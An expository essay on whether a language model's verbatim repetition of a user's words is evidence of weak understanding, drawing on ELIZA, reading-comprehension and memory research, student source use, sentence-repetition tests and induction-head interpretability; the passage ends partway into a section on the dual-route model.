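# Verbatim Reuse of User Wording as Evidence About a Language Model's Understanding

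## The inference from repeated words to weak understanding

Verbatim reuse is a language model's exact repetition of a run of words from the user's text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this often, and people who notice it tend to conclude that the model has not understood them. Teachers reason the same way when they ask for an answer "in your own words" and distrust one that repeats the textbook's wording. Whether this inference is justified for a language model depends on what "understanding" means and on how often models that do understand still repeat their users' words.

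Suppose a user writes, "The water bill doubled after the plumber came. Who should I call?" The model answers, "If the water bill doubled after the plumber came, close every tap and look at the meter. If the dial still moves, water is escaping somewhere, so call the plumber back. If it stands still, ask the water company to check the reading." The advice is sensible, although the reply repeats eight of the user's words in order, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign of weak understanding. Rewording them would have had no obvious benefit.

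The user's message here is the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts to write. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time from those that came before. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Older designs compressed the text they had read into a summary of fixed size, which lost detail. The transformer, the design behind present models, processes the whole input at once, so the prompt stays available while the model writes. The model can therefore repeat eight words of the prompt without recalling them from memory, much as a person can quote from a letter in front of them.

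Researchers usually measure repeated wording by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The eight repeated words contain six 3-grams (such as "the water bill" and "water bill doubled"), and all six appear in the reply, with one difference in capitalization.

### Forms of reuse

The reply about the water bill repeats the user's sentence to state the condition for its advice. Other replies could repeat the same words for different reasons.

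A prompt echo is a failure in which the reply begins by copying the prompt instead of answering it. For example, a user writes "The water bill doubled after the plumber came. Who should I call?" and the reply begins with the same two sentences. Chatbots did this before large language models existed. *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (2017) gives examples from a chatbot that picks its replies from a store of existing sentences. For the input "What are your strengths?", two of the three versions of the system ranked the identical question as the best reply, presumably because no other stored sentence resembled the input as closely.

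Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) measured echoing in modern models in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. They counted an output as an echo only when it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens, deliberately excluding ordinary answers that quote or reuse the prompt further down. On one set of 384 prompts, with random word choice switched off, echo rates ranged from 0.52% for Qwen3.5 4B to 12.5% for SmolLM2 1.7B, both small models. The researchers had fed each model's reply back to it as a new prompt ten times, so many of the final prompts asked for nothing. They warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often chatbots echo in ordinary use.

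A reply that quotes the user's words in order to discuss them has to repeat them verbatim, as in "You say the bill doubled 'after the plumber came'. Was that in the same month?"

Reusing the user's terms is a looser form of repetition. The model writes "plumber" and "water bill" because the user did, but it puts them in its own sentences and usually repeats only a word or two in a row.

A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, often begins by repeating or rewording the question. *EchoPrompt* (2023) used restatement as a prompting technique by adding the line "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step" to the prompt, and performance improved on arithmetic, reading comprehension and logical reasoning. This result is little evidence about models that restate a question without being told to, but it is some evidence against the idea that repeating a question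 is merely a symptom of having missed its point.

### A working definition of understanding

According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers remain deeply divided over whether a model understands what it reads and writes, even when it draws the sort of inference people draw between the lines. (The textbook's example is the colleague whom someone praises only for being always on time.) A test needs something more definite than the bare word, and for present purposes understanding is a set of abilities:

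- Recognising the same meaning in other words. "Since the plumber's visit we pay twice as much for water" is a paraphrase of the user's complaint, and a model that understands it should give much the same advice.
- Noticing a changed meaning. "The water bill doubled before the plumber came" differs from the original by one word, and it clears the plumber.
- Drawing inferences. The user never mentioned a leak.
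- Acting correctly, which here means telling the user something that will find the fault.

Weak understanding is poor performance on these, and it comes in degrees. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls roughly this kind of understanding "functional understanding", "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", and distinguishes it from the embodied, experienced understanding that humans have.

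Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, call a definition of this type ability-based because it judges understanding by performance. A model-based definition instead requires the right representations inside the system. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP returns recorded measurements from a table and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, ignoring air friction, and scores 76%. Judged by these scores, LOOK-UP understands falling better, but only EQUATION can answer for a time that is missing from the table. An ability-based definition can account for this if the test includes cases that are new to the system. For language, that means new wordings and new situations, since a model might have stored the right response to a familiar one.

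Some philosophers would reject any such definition because they deny that behaviour is ever enough for understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) presented the Chinese Room argument. He imagined himself locked in a room, using an English rulebook to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself produce understanding. The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man understands nothing but the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter among its defenders. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, become the whole system, and still not know what a single symbol means. Block,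 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defined a less sweeping position, psychologism, on which two systems could behave alike in every possible circumstance and yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. Neither position singles out repetition. If Searle is right, a program that paraphrases well understands no more than one that copies, and forbidding the man to hand back any symbols he had received would not produce understanding.

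### ELIZA

ELIZA, an early program built by Weizenbaum (1966), repeated its users' words with none of the four abilities. It carried on typed conversations, most convincingly in the role of a psychotherapist. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The program had replaced "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", dropped the "well", and kept the other words.

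ELIZA used templates. It scanned the input for keywords from a list (the largest at the time had about 50), chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it, and put a piece of the sentence into a stock phrase. One template matched sentences that contained "you" and ended in "me", and its rule put the words in between into "What makes you think I … you". So "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". A simpler rule turned "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", in Weizenbaum's words "independently of the meaning of BLAH", so "I am Tuesday" would produce "How long have you been Tuesday".

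Small changes of wording could make a template fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. A template that allowed exactly one word between "you" and "me" would match "It seems that you hate me" but not "It seems you love and hate me", which has three words there.

ELIZA also shows that avoiding repetition can require as little understanding as repeating. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "I know everybody laughed at me". If the keyword "I" determines the reply, a typical result is "You say you know everybody laughed at you", which is nearly verbatim. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher, so the program could instead reply "Who in particular are you thinking of", which shares no words with the input and sounds much more perceptive. The two replies differ only because of a keyword's rank, so a reader who judged ELIZA by word overlap would mistake a change in that rank for a gain in understanding.

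ELIZA's users often took its repetition of their words kindly. Weizenbaum thought this was because people assume a therapist has a purpose. When a psychiatrist hears "I went for a long boat ride" and answers "Tell me about boats", people assume he has a reason for asking rather than that he knows nothing about boats. This assumption helped users keep a sense of "being heard and understood", although they were supplying the background knowledge they attributed to the program. The same repetition now makes readers suspect weak understanding, and in ELIZA's case that suspicion would have been correct.

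### The argument, step by step

Written out, the inference from repetition to weak understanding looks like this:

1. A speaker who understands a text can restate it in other words.
2. Repeating a text needs only its surface form, the exact words in their order.
3. So repetition is likelier from a speaker who understands poorly than from one who understands well.
4. So repetition is evidence of weak understanding.

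ELIZA is enough to prove premise (2). Premise (1) is nearly true by definition, given the list of abilities above. We can grant it, though one could quibble that recognising a paraphrase is easier than producing one, and that many people can follow sentences in a foreign language that they could not reword.

Even if a speaker who understands a text can restate it, they may not do so. A pharmacist who could explain "twice daily with food" in a dozen ways will still repeat it word for word when a customer asks what the label means, before adding anything else. A programmer helping with an error message copies it exactly, since a reworded one is useless for searching. People who understand a text have many reasons to keep its wording, such as being precise or showing the other person which part of the question they are answering.

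Premise (2) has a similar gap, since a weak speaker may be able to repeat words without usually doing so. A speaker who has not grasped a text can also change the subject, offer a fluent but mistaken paraphrase, or fall back on a remark that fits anything, as ELIZA did with "IN WHAT WAY".

Step (3), that weak speakers are more likely to repeat the other person's words than strong ones, does not follow from the premises. The premises are only about what each speaker is able to do, while (3) is about how often they do it. If strong speakers repeated the other person's words in half of their replies, and weak speakers in only a tenth because they mostly wandered off the subject, both premises would be true and (3) would be false.

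The comparison in (3) becomes plausible when everyone is told to put the text in their own words. Most speakers who can restate it then will, while the rest can do little except copy or guess. But people who ask a chatbot about a water bill rarely give that instruction.

The inference faces a further difficulty when the speaker is a language model. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that in people, different abilities occur together reliably enough for one to be evidence of the others. Someone who explains a thing well can usually also predict it and diagnose its faults, and a failure to explain is evidence against the other abilities. A language model's output, they contend, comes from many parallel mechanisms of varying quality, and copying is only one of them. If they are right, eight repeated words may show that copying prevailed for those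 eight words, while other parts of the model worked out the advice about the meter. Queloz and Beckmann also warn that a competent answer may rest on shortcuts, none of which counts as understanding. Their argument weakens the inference from repetition to weak understanding, but it does not support inferring strong understanding from anything else in the reply.

### How much evidence one repetition gives

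Step (4) does follow from step (3). An observation favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. Here the ratio is

P(repeats | weak understanding) ÷ P(repeats | strong understanding).

To use it, multiply the odds one held beforehand by the ratio, which gives the odds to hold afterwards.

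Suppose there are 100 weak models, which understand poorly, and 100 strong ones, which understand well. If weak models repeat the user's phrase 60% of the time and strong ones 50%, then 60 weak models and 50 strong ones repeat it. The probability that a model that repeats the phrase is weak is 60/110, or about 55%, up five points from the initial 50%. If strong models repeat the phrase only 6% of the time, then 60 weak models and 6 strong ones repeat it, and the probability is 60/66, or about 91%.

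| Weak models repeat | Strong models repeat | Likelihood ratio | Probability of weakness after one repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |

In the first three rows, the figure for weak models stays the same and only the figure for strong models changes. People tend to leave out the figure for strong models when they collect examples of bad replies full of borrowed phrases. In the last row, strong models repeat more than weak ones, so a repeated phrase should slightly increase confidence that the model understood.

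The probability that a model is weak also depends on how common weak models are. If one model in ten is weak, even the likelihood ratio of 10 raises that probability to only about 53%.

Observing ten replies instead of one adds little evidence. If weak models repeat the user's wording in 60% of replies and strong models in 50%, a weak model will typically repeat it in six replies out of ten. Each repetition multiplies the odds that the model is weak by 1.2, and each of the other four replies multiplies them by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%), for a product of about 1.22. Starting from even odds, the probability of weakness is then 55%, about the same as after a single repetition. This calculation probably overstates the evidence because it treats the replies as independent, and one model's replies to similar prompts are likely to resemble each other.

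The two rates will also differ from one form of reuse to another. The ratio is probably close to 1 for quotation, since anyone who quotes repeats the words, whether or not they understand them. Prompt echo looks like the most promising case for the inference, because a reply that only repeats the question has plainly failed as an answer. Okulska and colleagues tested two sizes of one model family, OLMo-2, which allows a rough check if size is taken as a stand-in for understanding. With 20 sampled replies to each of 384 prompts, the version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) echoed 0.94% of the time and the version with 13 billion 0.38%. That ratio of about 2.5 would raise a 50% probability of weak understanding to 71%. On their other set of 384 prompts, the rates were 0.27% and 0.29%, a ratio just under 1. With random word choice switched off, the larger model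 echoed four prompts from the first set and the smaller model echoed one. Two models and a handful of echoes are too little evidence to settle the ratio, but they show no sign of the tenfold gap that the confident version of the inference requires.

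## What repetition shows about human readers and speakers

Teachers and psychologists distrusted repeated wording as a sign of understanding long before chatbots existed. Much of their evidence comes from reading tests, in which an examiner has to decide whether someone who answers correctly understood the passage or only remembered its words. More evidence comes from student essays, children's language tests and jobs in which people repeat instructions aloud, and the evidence as a whole is mixed.

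### Why comprehension tests change the words

A pupil who reads "The frand slemmed the dorvle" can correctly answer the question "What did the frand slem?" with "the dorvle", although the sentence means nothing. The question reuses the sentence's wording, so the pupil only has to find the matching words and copy what follows them. This also works on meaningful sentences, so a right answer to such a question is weak evidence that the pupil understood the sentence.

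In 1972 the educational researcher Anderson complained that his colleagues had not yet learned to write tests with "a clear and consistent definition of the things being counted". He wanted to give examiners the distinctions they need to determine whether a person has comprehended what they were taught. Royer and Cunningham (1978), in *On the Theory and Measurement of Reading Comprehension*, cite him in support of one such distinction, between the meaning of a message and its form. On their account, a person who comprehends a message stores its meaning and loses its form. Rote learning can preserve the form without the meaning, as when someone memorises a phrase in a language they do not speak.

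A reader can also know every word in a sentence without understanding it. Royer and Cunningham borrow an example from the psychologists Bransford and McCarrell: "The notes were sour because the seam split." Any English speaker can repeat this sentence and can answer "Why were the notes sour?" with "Because the seam split". Yet most people don't know what it is about until they are given the word "bagpipe". They can repeat the sentence equally well before and after that hint, so repeating it is not evidence of whether they have understood it.

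Examiners also face a problem with the bagpipe example, because a pupil who has never heard of a bagpipe will fail for lack of knowledge rather than lack of reading skill. Royer and Cunningham thought most reading tests of their day could not distinguish these two causes of failure. They recommended passages on subjects the pupils already knew. They also liked having pupils choose the picture that matches a text, because pupils cannot answer by copying words.

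### How quickly wording fades

A reworded question is fairest to readers who have forgotten the original wording, and people forget exact wording quickly. Royer and Cunningham rely here on a 1967 experiment in which 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard one sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage. Some of these test sentences had a new meaning, while others changed only the form, for example from active to passive. Listeners who heard the test sentence immediately after the original did well on every kind of change. When another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage came in between, roughly 20 to 40 seconds of speech, listeners did little better than chance on changes of grammatical form but still caught most changes of meaning.

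In every experiment in *On asking people questions about what they are reading* (1975), readers who had just finished a passage scored higher on questions that used its wording than on paraphrased ones. A week later, their scores had fallen more on the verbatim questions than on the paraphrased ones. The chapter favours the explanation that people have at least two kinds of memory for a text, a short-lived one close to its surface form and a more durable one for its meaning. An examiner who asks verbatim questions straight after the reading therefore gives credit for the short-lived kind.

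*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) divides memory for a text into three levels. The surface level holds the exact wording. The textbase holds the ideas the text states, regardless of wording. The situation model holds the situation the text describes, including details the reader fills in from general knowledge.

To measure each level separately, they used data that Zimny, one of the researchers, had collected with 18 short stories about familiar events such as a trip to the cinema. Readers saw test sentences and said whether each had appeared in the story. If a story says that Nick looked at the newspaper to find out what was on, the sentence "He looked at the newspaper" matches the reader's memory at all three levels. "Nick studied the newspaper" is a paraphrase and matches only the textbase and the situation model. "Nick wanted to see a film" is an inference that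 the story never states, so it matches only the situation model. If readers accept the verbatim sentence more readily than the paraphrase, the difference must come from memory for the wording. In the same way, the score for paraphrases minus the score for inferences isolates the textbase, and the score for inferences minus the score for new but plausible sentences isolates the situation model.

One group of readers took the test immediately, and others took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days. Memory for wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for the stated ideas started strong and declined but was still above zero after four days. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warn in a footnote that these rates depend on the material and the task, and that other experiments often find lasting memory for surface features.

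Their second experiment is some of the best evidence for the suspicion about repetition. It compared readers who knew a subject well with novices, who lacked an adequate grasp of the situation a text described. The novices judged test sentences quickly, using the wording and stated ideas. The experts used these too but also consulted their situation model, which took longer. Weak understanding therefore went with a heavier reliance on the text itself, at least when people were deciding whether a sentence was true to a passage.

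People can remember some wording for much longer than half a minute. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, had 41 students read 32 pages of a popular book on neuroscience, supposedly to judge its teaching quality. A surprise test then showed them each page in two versions that differed in one unimportant word, such as the German equivalents of "current" and "present", and asked which one they had read. After a correction for guessing, which would be right half the time, the students remembered about 21% of the tested words immediately and about 7% a week later, a figure only just distinguishable from zero. They were unaware of many of these memories, since they were right more often than chance even on answers they described as guesses. Such memories are too weak to let anyone recite a chapter, so the older conclusion holds for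 practical purposes. A person who reproduces a long passage word for word has usually memorised it deliberately or still has it in front of them.

### The Sentence Verification Technique

Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979), in *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*, turned these ideas about memory into a test. A child reads a passage of twelve sentences, turns the page, and marks each of sixteen test sentences as "old" or "new" without looking back. A sentence counts as old if it means the same as one in the passage, whatever its wording. Here are the four kinds of test sentence for a passage about snow:

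| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One drift was piled against the garage door. | old |
| Paraphrase | One mound blocked the entrance to the garage. | old |
| Meaning change | One drift was piled against the cellar door. | new |
| Distractor | If it kept snowing the schools would be closed next week. | new |

The meaning change keeps seven of the original's eight words and four of its six 3-grams. The paraphrase keeps only "one", "the" and "garage", and none of the 3-grams. A child who judges sentences by repeated wording will therefore get both wrong, but the original and the distractor right.

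The first experiment tested 21 fifth-graders and 33 sixth-graders, children of about ten to twelve, from a small school district in Illinois. Their teachers picked unfamiliar texts at three levels of difficulty: two grades below the class's average reading level, at that level, and two grades above it. The researchers wrote all four versions of every sentence in each passage, and a computer drew a different set of sixteen for each child. The first eight came from the first half of the passage, so no child would begin with a sentence still fresh in short-term memory. After a day of training, each child read six passages twice each and judged 96 sentences in all.

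Fifth-graders reading at grade level got 89% of the originals and 90% of the distractors right, but only 54% of the paraphrases and 73% of the meaning changes.

Raw percentages like these can mislead, because children differ in how readily they say "old". One who says it at the slightest feeling of familiarity will do well on originals and paraphrases and badly on the rest, without having understood more or less than a cautious classmate. The score d′ (pronounced "d-prime") removes this leaning. It compares how often someone says "old" to old sentences, the hit rate, with how often they say it to new ones, the false-alarm rate:

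d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. A person who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, whichever answer they favor, so their d′ is 0.

For the fifth-graders at grade level, the hit rate on originals was 0.89 and the false-alarm rate on distractors was 0.10. The z values are 1.23 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.5. The hit rate on paraphrases was 0.54 and the false-alarm rate on meaning changes was 0.27, with z values of 0.10 and −0.61, so d′ is about 0.7. The same children, reading the same passages, look like strong readers when scored on originals and distractors but rather weak ones when scored on paraphrases and meaning changes. Royer and colleagues calculated a single d′ for each child across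 all four sentence types, which hides this gap.

| Fifth-graders' text | Originals right | Distractors right | d′ for this pair | Paraphrases right | Meaning changes right | d′ for this pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two grades below level | 93% | 97% | 3.4 | 67% | 74% | 1.1 |
| At level | 89% | 90% | 2.5 | 54% | 73% | 0.7 |
| Two grades above level | 80% | 92% | 2.2 | 56% | 54% | 0.3 |

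(The d′ values in the table use group averages, so they are approximate.)

Royer and colleagues suggested that the test might reveal how a poor reader goes wrong. They imagined one reader who goes word by word and has trouble grasping what the words mean. This reader might do perfectly on originals and distractors, because their words either all match the passage or all differ from it, but very badly on paraphrases and meaning changes. A second reader pays too little attention to the words and fills in the passage from general knowledge. This reader would accept paraphrases, overlook the cellar door, and perhaps accept the sentence about closing the schools because it fits the theme. Both understand the passage poorly, but only the word-by-word reader relies on its exact wording.

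The results partly fit the word-by-word reader. On the hardest texts, fifth-graders wrongly accepted 46% of meaning changes but only 8% of distractors, so familiar words evidently made them more likely to answer "old". They also accepted 56% of paraphrases, so familiar meaning had the same effect. A child who only matched words would accept more meaning changes than paraphrases, which would give a d′ below zero on that pair. Neither grade did this at any level of difficulty. The sixth-graders' lowest d′ was about 0.3, also on the hardest texts. These are averages, so a few children could still have been reading word by word.

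Some of the trouble with paraphrases may come from the test sentences. A drift can be piled against a garage door without blocking the entrance, so a careful child could reasonably call the sentence "One mound blocked the entrance to the garage" new. The researchers wrote their test sentences by intuition and said the technique needed proper rules for writing them.

Children who read better also tended to score higher. In the first experiment, the percentage correct had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect) with the children's scores on a standard reading test. In a second experiment, with 20 fourth-graders and 22 sixth-graders, the correlation with a different reading test was 0.49. Royer and colleagues called these correlations only suggestive because the groups were small.

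Royer and colleagues also took the second experiment as proof that plain accuracy can hide a real difference in comprehension. Fourth-graders and sixth-graders who read the same texts both got 84% right, but their average d′ scores were 1.38 and about 2.5. This conclusion deserves some caution, because when half the sentences are old and half new, a reader with a d′ of 1.38, as normally defined, cannot get more than about 75% right. Either the researchers calculated d′ in some other way or one of the figures is wrong. The values in the table above come straight from the accuracy rates and do not have this problem.

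Later researchers have kept the design but changed the proportions of sentence types. *Psychometric validation of the Sentence Verification Technique to assess L2 reading comprehension* (Pichette, Béland and colleagues, 2014) describes a test for adults learning English in which each passage has sixteen test sentences, made up of two originals, five paraphrases, five meaning changes and four distractors. The researchers followed Royer's later advice that paraphrases and meaning changes better separate good readers from poor ones, since nearly everyone gets the other two kinds right. They also avoided stories full of numbers, which would have tested rote memory. They gave the test to 171 French-speaking university students and dropped three who had not taken it seriously. The remaining students averaged between 74% and 91% on the four passages, with the lowest score on the hardest text. The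 test items agreed well with one another (internal consistency), which makes the scores dependable. But a test can be consistent without measuring comprehension, and the stronger reason to trust this one is still the logic of its paraphrases and meaning changes.

### Copying in student essays

Writing teachers have a harder time judging what repeated wording shows about understanding, because they see only the finished essay. In *Writing from Sources, Writing from Sentences*, Howard, Rodrigue and Serviss (2010) examined 18 student research papers and found no summary of a source in any of them. The students had instead quoted, paraphrased or copied individual sentences, or had used patchwriting, restating a passage while staying close to its wording or sentence structure. They argue that writing from single sentences "does not compel the writer to understand the source".

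The claim is, correctly, only that a student could have written such a paper without understanding the sources. It leaves open how many of the 18 had failed to understand them.

The Citation Project repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Jamieson (2013), in *Reading and Engaging Sources*, reports on 174 papers by first-year students at 16 American colleges and universities. Coders found the sources and compared them with all 1,911 citations in the sampled pages:

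| How the student used the source | Share of citations | Papers with at least one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation, marked as such | 41.5% | 91.4% |
| Paraphrase | 31.9% | 77.6% |
| Patchwriting | 16.0% | 52.3% |
| Summary | 6.3% | 40.8% |
| Copying without quotation marks | 4.3% | 19.0% |

About 94% of the citations drew on only one or two sentences of the source, and 46% were to its first page. Jamieson concludes from this that we cannot be confident the students understood their sources, or even read them. The page numbers are arguably better evidence of shallow reading than the copied words. A student who understood the first page perfectly but read no further would produce the same pattern.

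Jamieson also supplies the main objection to reading patchwriting as a failure to understand. One student cited the same web page about marijuana research three times in one paper, and Jamieson compares two of the passages. In one, the student kept 27 of the source sentence's 41 words unchanged. In the other, the student combined two sentences into one, in new words, and correctly explained what the figures meant. Most papers with patchwriting also contained a proper paraphrase somewhere, often of the same source. It would be odd if students' understanding changed that often. Perhaps some sentences were harder to reword, or the student was in more of a hurry.

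Rewording a text is a separate skill from understanding it. Jamieson quotes the reading researcher Winograd, who observed that students who summarise badly may understand a text and know what matters in it but be unable to condense it. A student writing in a second language may understand a sentence but have no other words for it. Habit also affects how much students reword. Many aim to finish a paper that meets the stated requirements. In a survey of assignment handouts that Jamieson cites, two-thirds of the handouts gave instructions on format, but few offered much help with finding or judging sources.

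Jamieson describes an experiment by the psychologist Miguel Roig in which some of these excuses don't apply. Roig asked 196 students to paraphrase a paragraph as well as they could without plagiarizing, and 68% copied at least one run of five or more words. Suppose 80 of every 100 students understood the paragraph. The likelihood ratio is highest if all 20 who did not understand it copied, which leaves 48 copiers among the 80 who did, or 60%. The ratio is then 100% divided by 60%, or about 1.7. If only half the students understood the paragraph, the maximum rises to about 2.8. In both cases, a copied phrase would be fairly weak evidence that a student did not understand, even though all of them were told to use their own words.

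A few small studies link copying to weaker reading. Kennedy, whose work Jamieson describes, watched students write essays from sources. The three fluent readers put the sources aside before they wrote, while the less fluent ones kept going back to them and inserting quotations while writing. In a class that Howard taught in 1986, nine of 26 students patchwrote when the material was complex. These observations make it plausible that people who understand less copy more. But the essay studies did not separately test how well the same students understood the same sources, so they don't show how much more.

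### When accurate repetition takes skill

Psychologists in another branch of the field treat exact repetition as evidence of language ability. In a sentence-repetition test, a child hears a sentence and tries to repeat it word for word. Repeating a short sentence requires little more than hearing and reproducing the sounds, but most people can't remember a long one as sounds alone. To repeat it correctly, a child has to reconstruct part of it from knowledge of grammar, and probably from its meaning as well.

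According to *First Steps into Language?*, sentence repetition tests are based on the reasoning that if a child can repeat a sentence with a certain structure, that structure should be part of the child's grammar. In that study, Dutch-speaking children heard twelve sentences from a robot on a laptop. Before the test, the experimenter coached them to avoid tricks such as repeating only the last word. *Re‐Evaluating the Role of Statistical Learning* used a harder version with 50 sentences, each 6 to 30 syllables long, half of them simple and half complex. Accuracy on such tests falls as the grammar gets more complicated, which would not happen if people were only repeating a list of sounds.

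*Memory and Language in Middle Childhood* (Hesketh and Conti-Ramsden, 2013) tested 197 eleven-year-olds with a history of specific language impairment and 75 without one. Specific language impairment is a marked difficulty with language that has no obvious cause such as deafness. The children with a history of it were significantly worse at repeating sentences, even those whose language difficulties had since resolved. In both groups, grammatical knowledge predicted how well a child could repeat sentences, but memory predicted it only among the children with a history of impairment.

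In these tests, speakers with weak language skills are less likely to repeat a sentence accurately than speakers with strong skills. Readers who suspect a chatbot of merely repeating their words expect the opposite. A poor score is harder to interpret. In *Bilingualism Does Not Hinder Grammatical Development in Down Syndrome*, ten children with Down syndrome repeated only about 10% of the sentences correctly, too few for some of the planned comparisons. Grammar was probably not the only obstacle, since verbal working memory is often weak in Down syndrome and seven of the ten children had a history of hearing loss. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a speaker knows what a sentence is about, because a speaker could easily repeat "The notes were sour because the seam split" without knowing what it refers to.

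Echolalia, the repetition of other people's speech, is common in autistic children and also occurs in toddlers who are learning to talk. Some echoes may involve no understanding, but a child who hears "Do you want some juice?" and answers "want some juice" may be saying yes. We have to judge from what the child does next, because the words would be the same either way. A child who reaches for the cup, and who stays silent or turns away when offered something unwelcome, is using the repetition as an answer. Other echoes may keep a conversation going or give the child time to work out what the speaker meant, much as an adult might mutter a difficult question back to themselves.

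Pilots read instructions back to air traffic control, and nurses who take prescriptions by telephone read them back to the doctor. The listener compares the repeated words with the intended ones to catch a wrong altitude or a misheard dose. Exact wording helps here because a loose paraphrase could hide the error. Read-back confirms little more than that the pilot or nurse heard the words correctly. A nurse can repeat "fifteen milligrams" without noticing that the dose is dangerous for this patient, and if the doctor misspoke, an accurate read-back will repeat the wrong dose. To check comprehension, the doctor would have to ask about something that wasn't in the order, such as what the nurse would do if the patient's blood pressure fell.

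### Text that stays in view

Researchers interpret exact wording in opposite ways in reading tests and sentence-repetition tests, but both interpretations depend on people forgetting exact wording quickly. In the Sentence Verification Technique, a child judges a paraphrase after turning the page, so a right answer has to come from memory of the meaning. In sentence repetition, a child forgets the sound of a long sentence before they can finish repeating it, so they have to use their knowledge of grammar to reconstruct the rest.

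Psychologists did consider the case in which the text stays available. Royer and Cunningham discuss John Carroll's proposal to keep memory out of comprehension tests. One of his options was to let people look back at the passage as often as they liked. Royer and Cunningham objected that comprehension and memory are too closely connected to separate in this way. They also noted that when readers can see the text, it is hard to write sensible questions that don't require an inference. For example, a reader who can look back at the snow passage can say what the drift was piled against without having understood it.

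Like that reader, a language model still has the text available when it answers. It can repeat a thirty-syllable sentence without relying on grammar to fill gaps, so accurate repetition that would be an achievement for a five-year-old is no sign of skill in a model. Nor does repeated wording show that the model failed to replace the words with their meaning, as it might in a person who recited a paragraph the next day, because the model can keep the meaning without losing the words. Zimny's readers lost the wording after four days, but a delay has no such effect on a model, because a passage at the top of a long prompt is still there, word for word, when the model reaches the question at the end.

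The closest human parallel to a model reusing a user's wording is a student writing an essay with the sources open. Researchers have also found it hardest to infer understanding from wording in this case. Of the four kinds of sentence in Royer's test, an examiner would learn almost nothing from originals and distractors about a reader who could look back, because the reader could sort them by matching words. Paraphrases and meaning changes would keep much of their value, and any version of the test for language models would have to rely on them. A reader with the passage open can easily find the sentence about the garage door, but still has to work out whether a mound that blocks the entrance is the same thing as a drift piled against it.

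## How a language model copies text from its prompt

ELIZA's templates were enough to prove premise (2), that repeating a text requires only its surface form. A language model has no hand-written templates, so researchers have to look for its copying mechanism inside the trained network. They mainly use ablation, in which they disable a component and see what the model can no longer do. They have found one mechanism that copies any tokens, whether or not they make sense, and another that copies words through their meaning. The two usually produce the same output on ordinary English.

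### Induction heads

A transformer uses attention to move information between positions in a text. At each position, components called attention heads compare the current token with the earlier ones, assign each earlier token a weight, and take information mostly from those with the highest weights. Llama-2-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of attention head that continues repeated text, as when a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next token.

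1. In an early layer, one head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" searches for an earlier position with "cat" on record as its predecessor. It finds "sat".
3. The head raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead from "sat" to "on", and so on through the sentence.

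An induction head follows the same rule whatever the tokens are. For example, it makes "kep" more likely after "zom kep dax. zom". Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must make that token more likely. Random tokens have no meaning to understand, so premise (2) holds for language models too.

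A match on one token is sometimes ambiguous. In the example, "the" comes before both "cat" and "mat" if we ignore the capital. Some induction heads use several recent tokens, and a head that matches on "on the" has only one place to continue from.

The evidence that induction heads matter is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on 34 models, but for large models their evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results of disabling every induction head in three models while they predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did far worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

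### The dual-route model

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words. They took the idea of two routes from psychologists who hold that people read by one route from letters to sounds and another straight to the meaning of a word. A brain injury can damage the letter-to-sound route and spare the other. One patient with such an injury read CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

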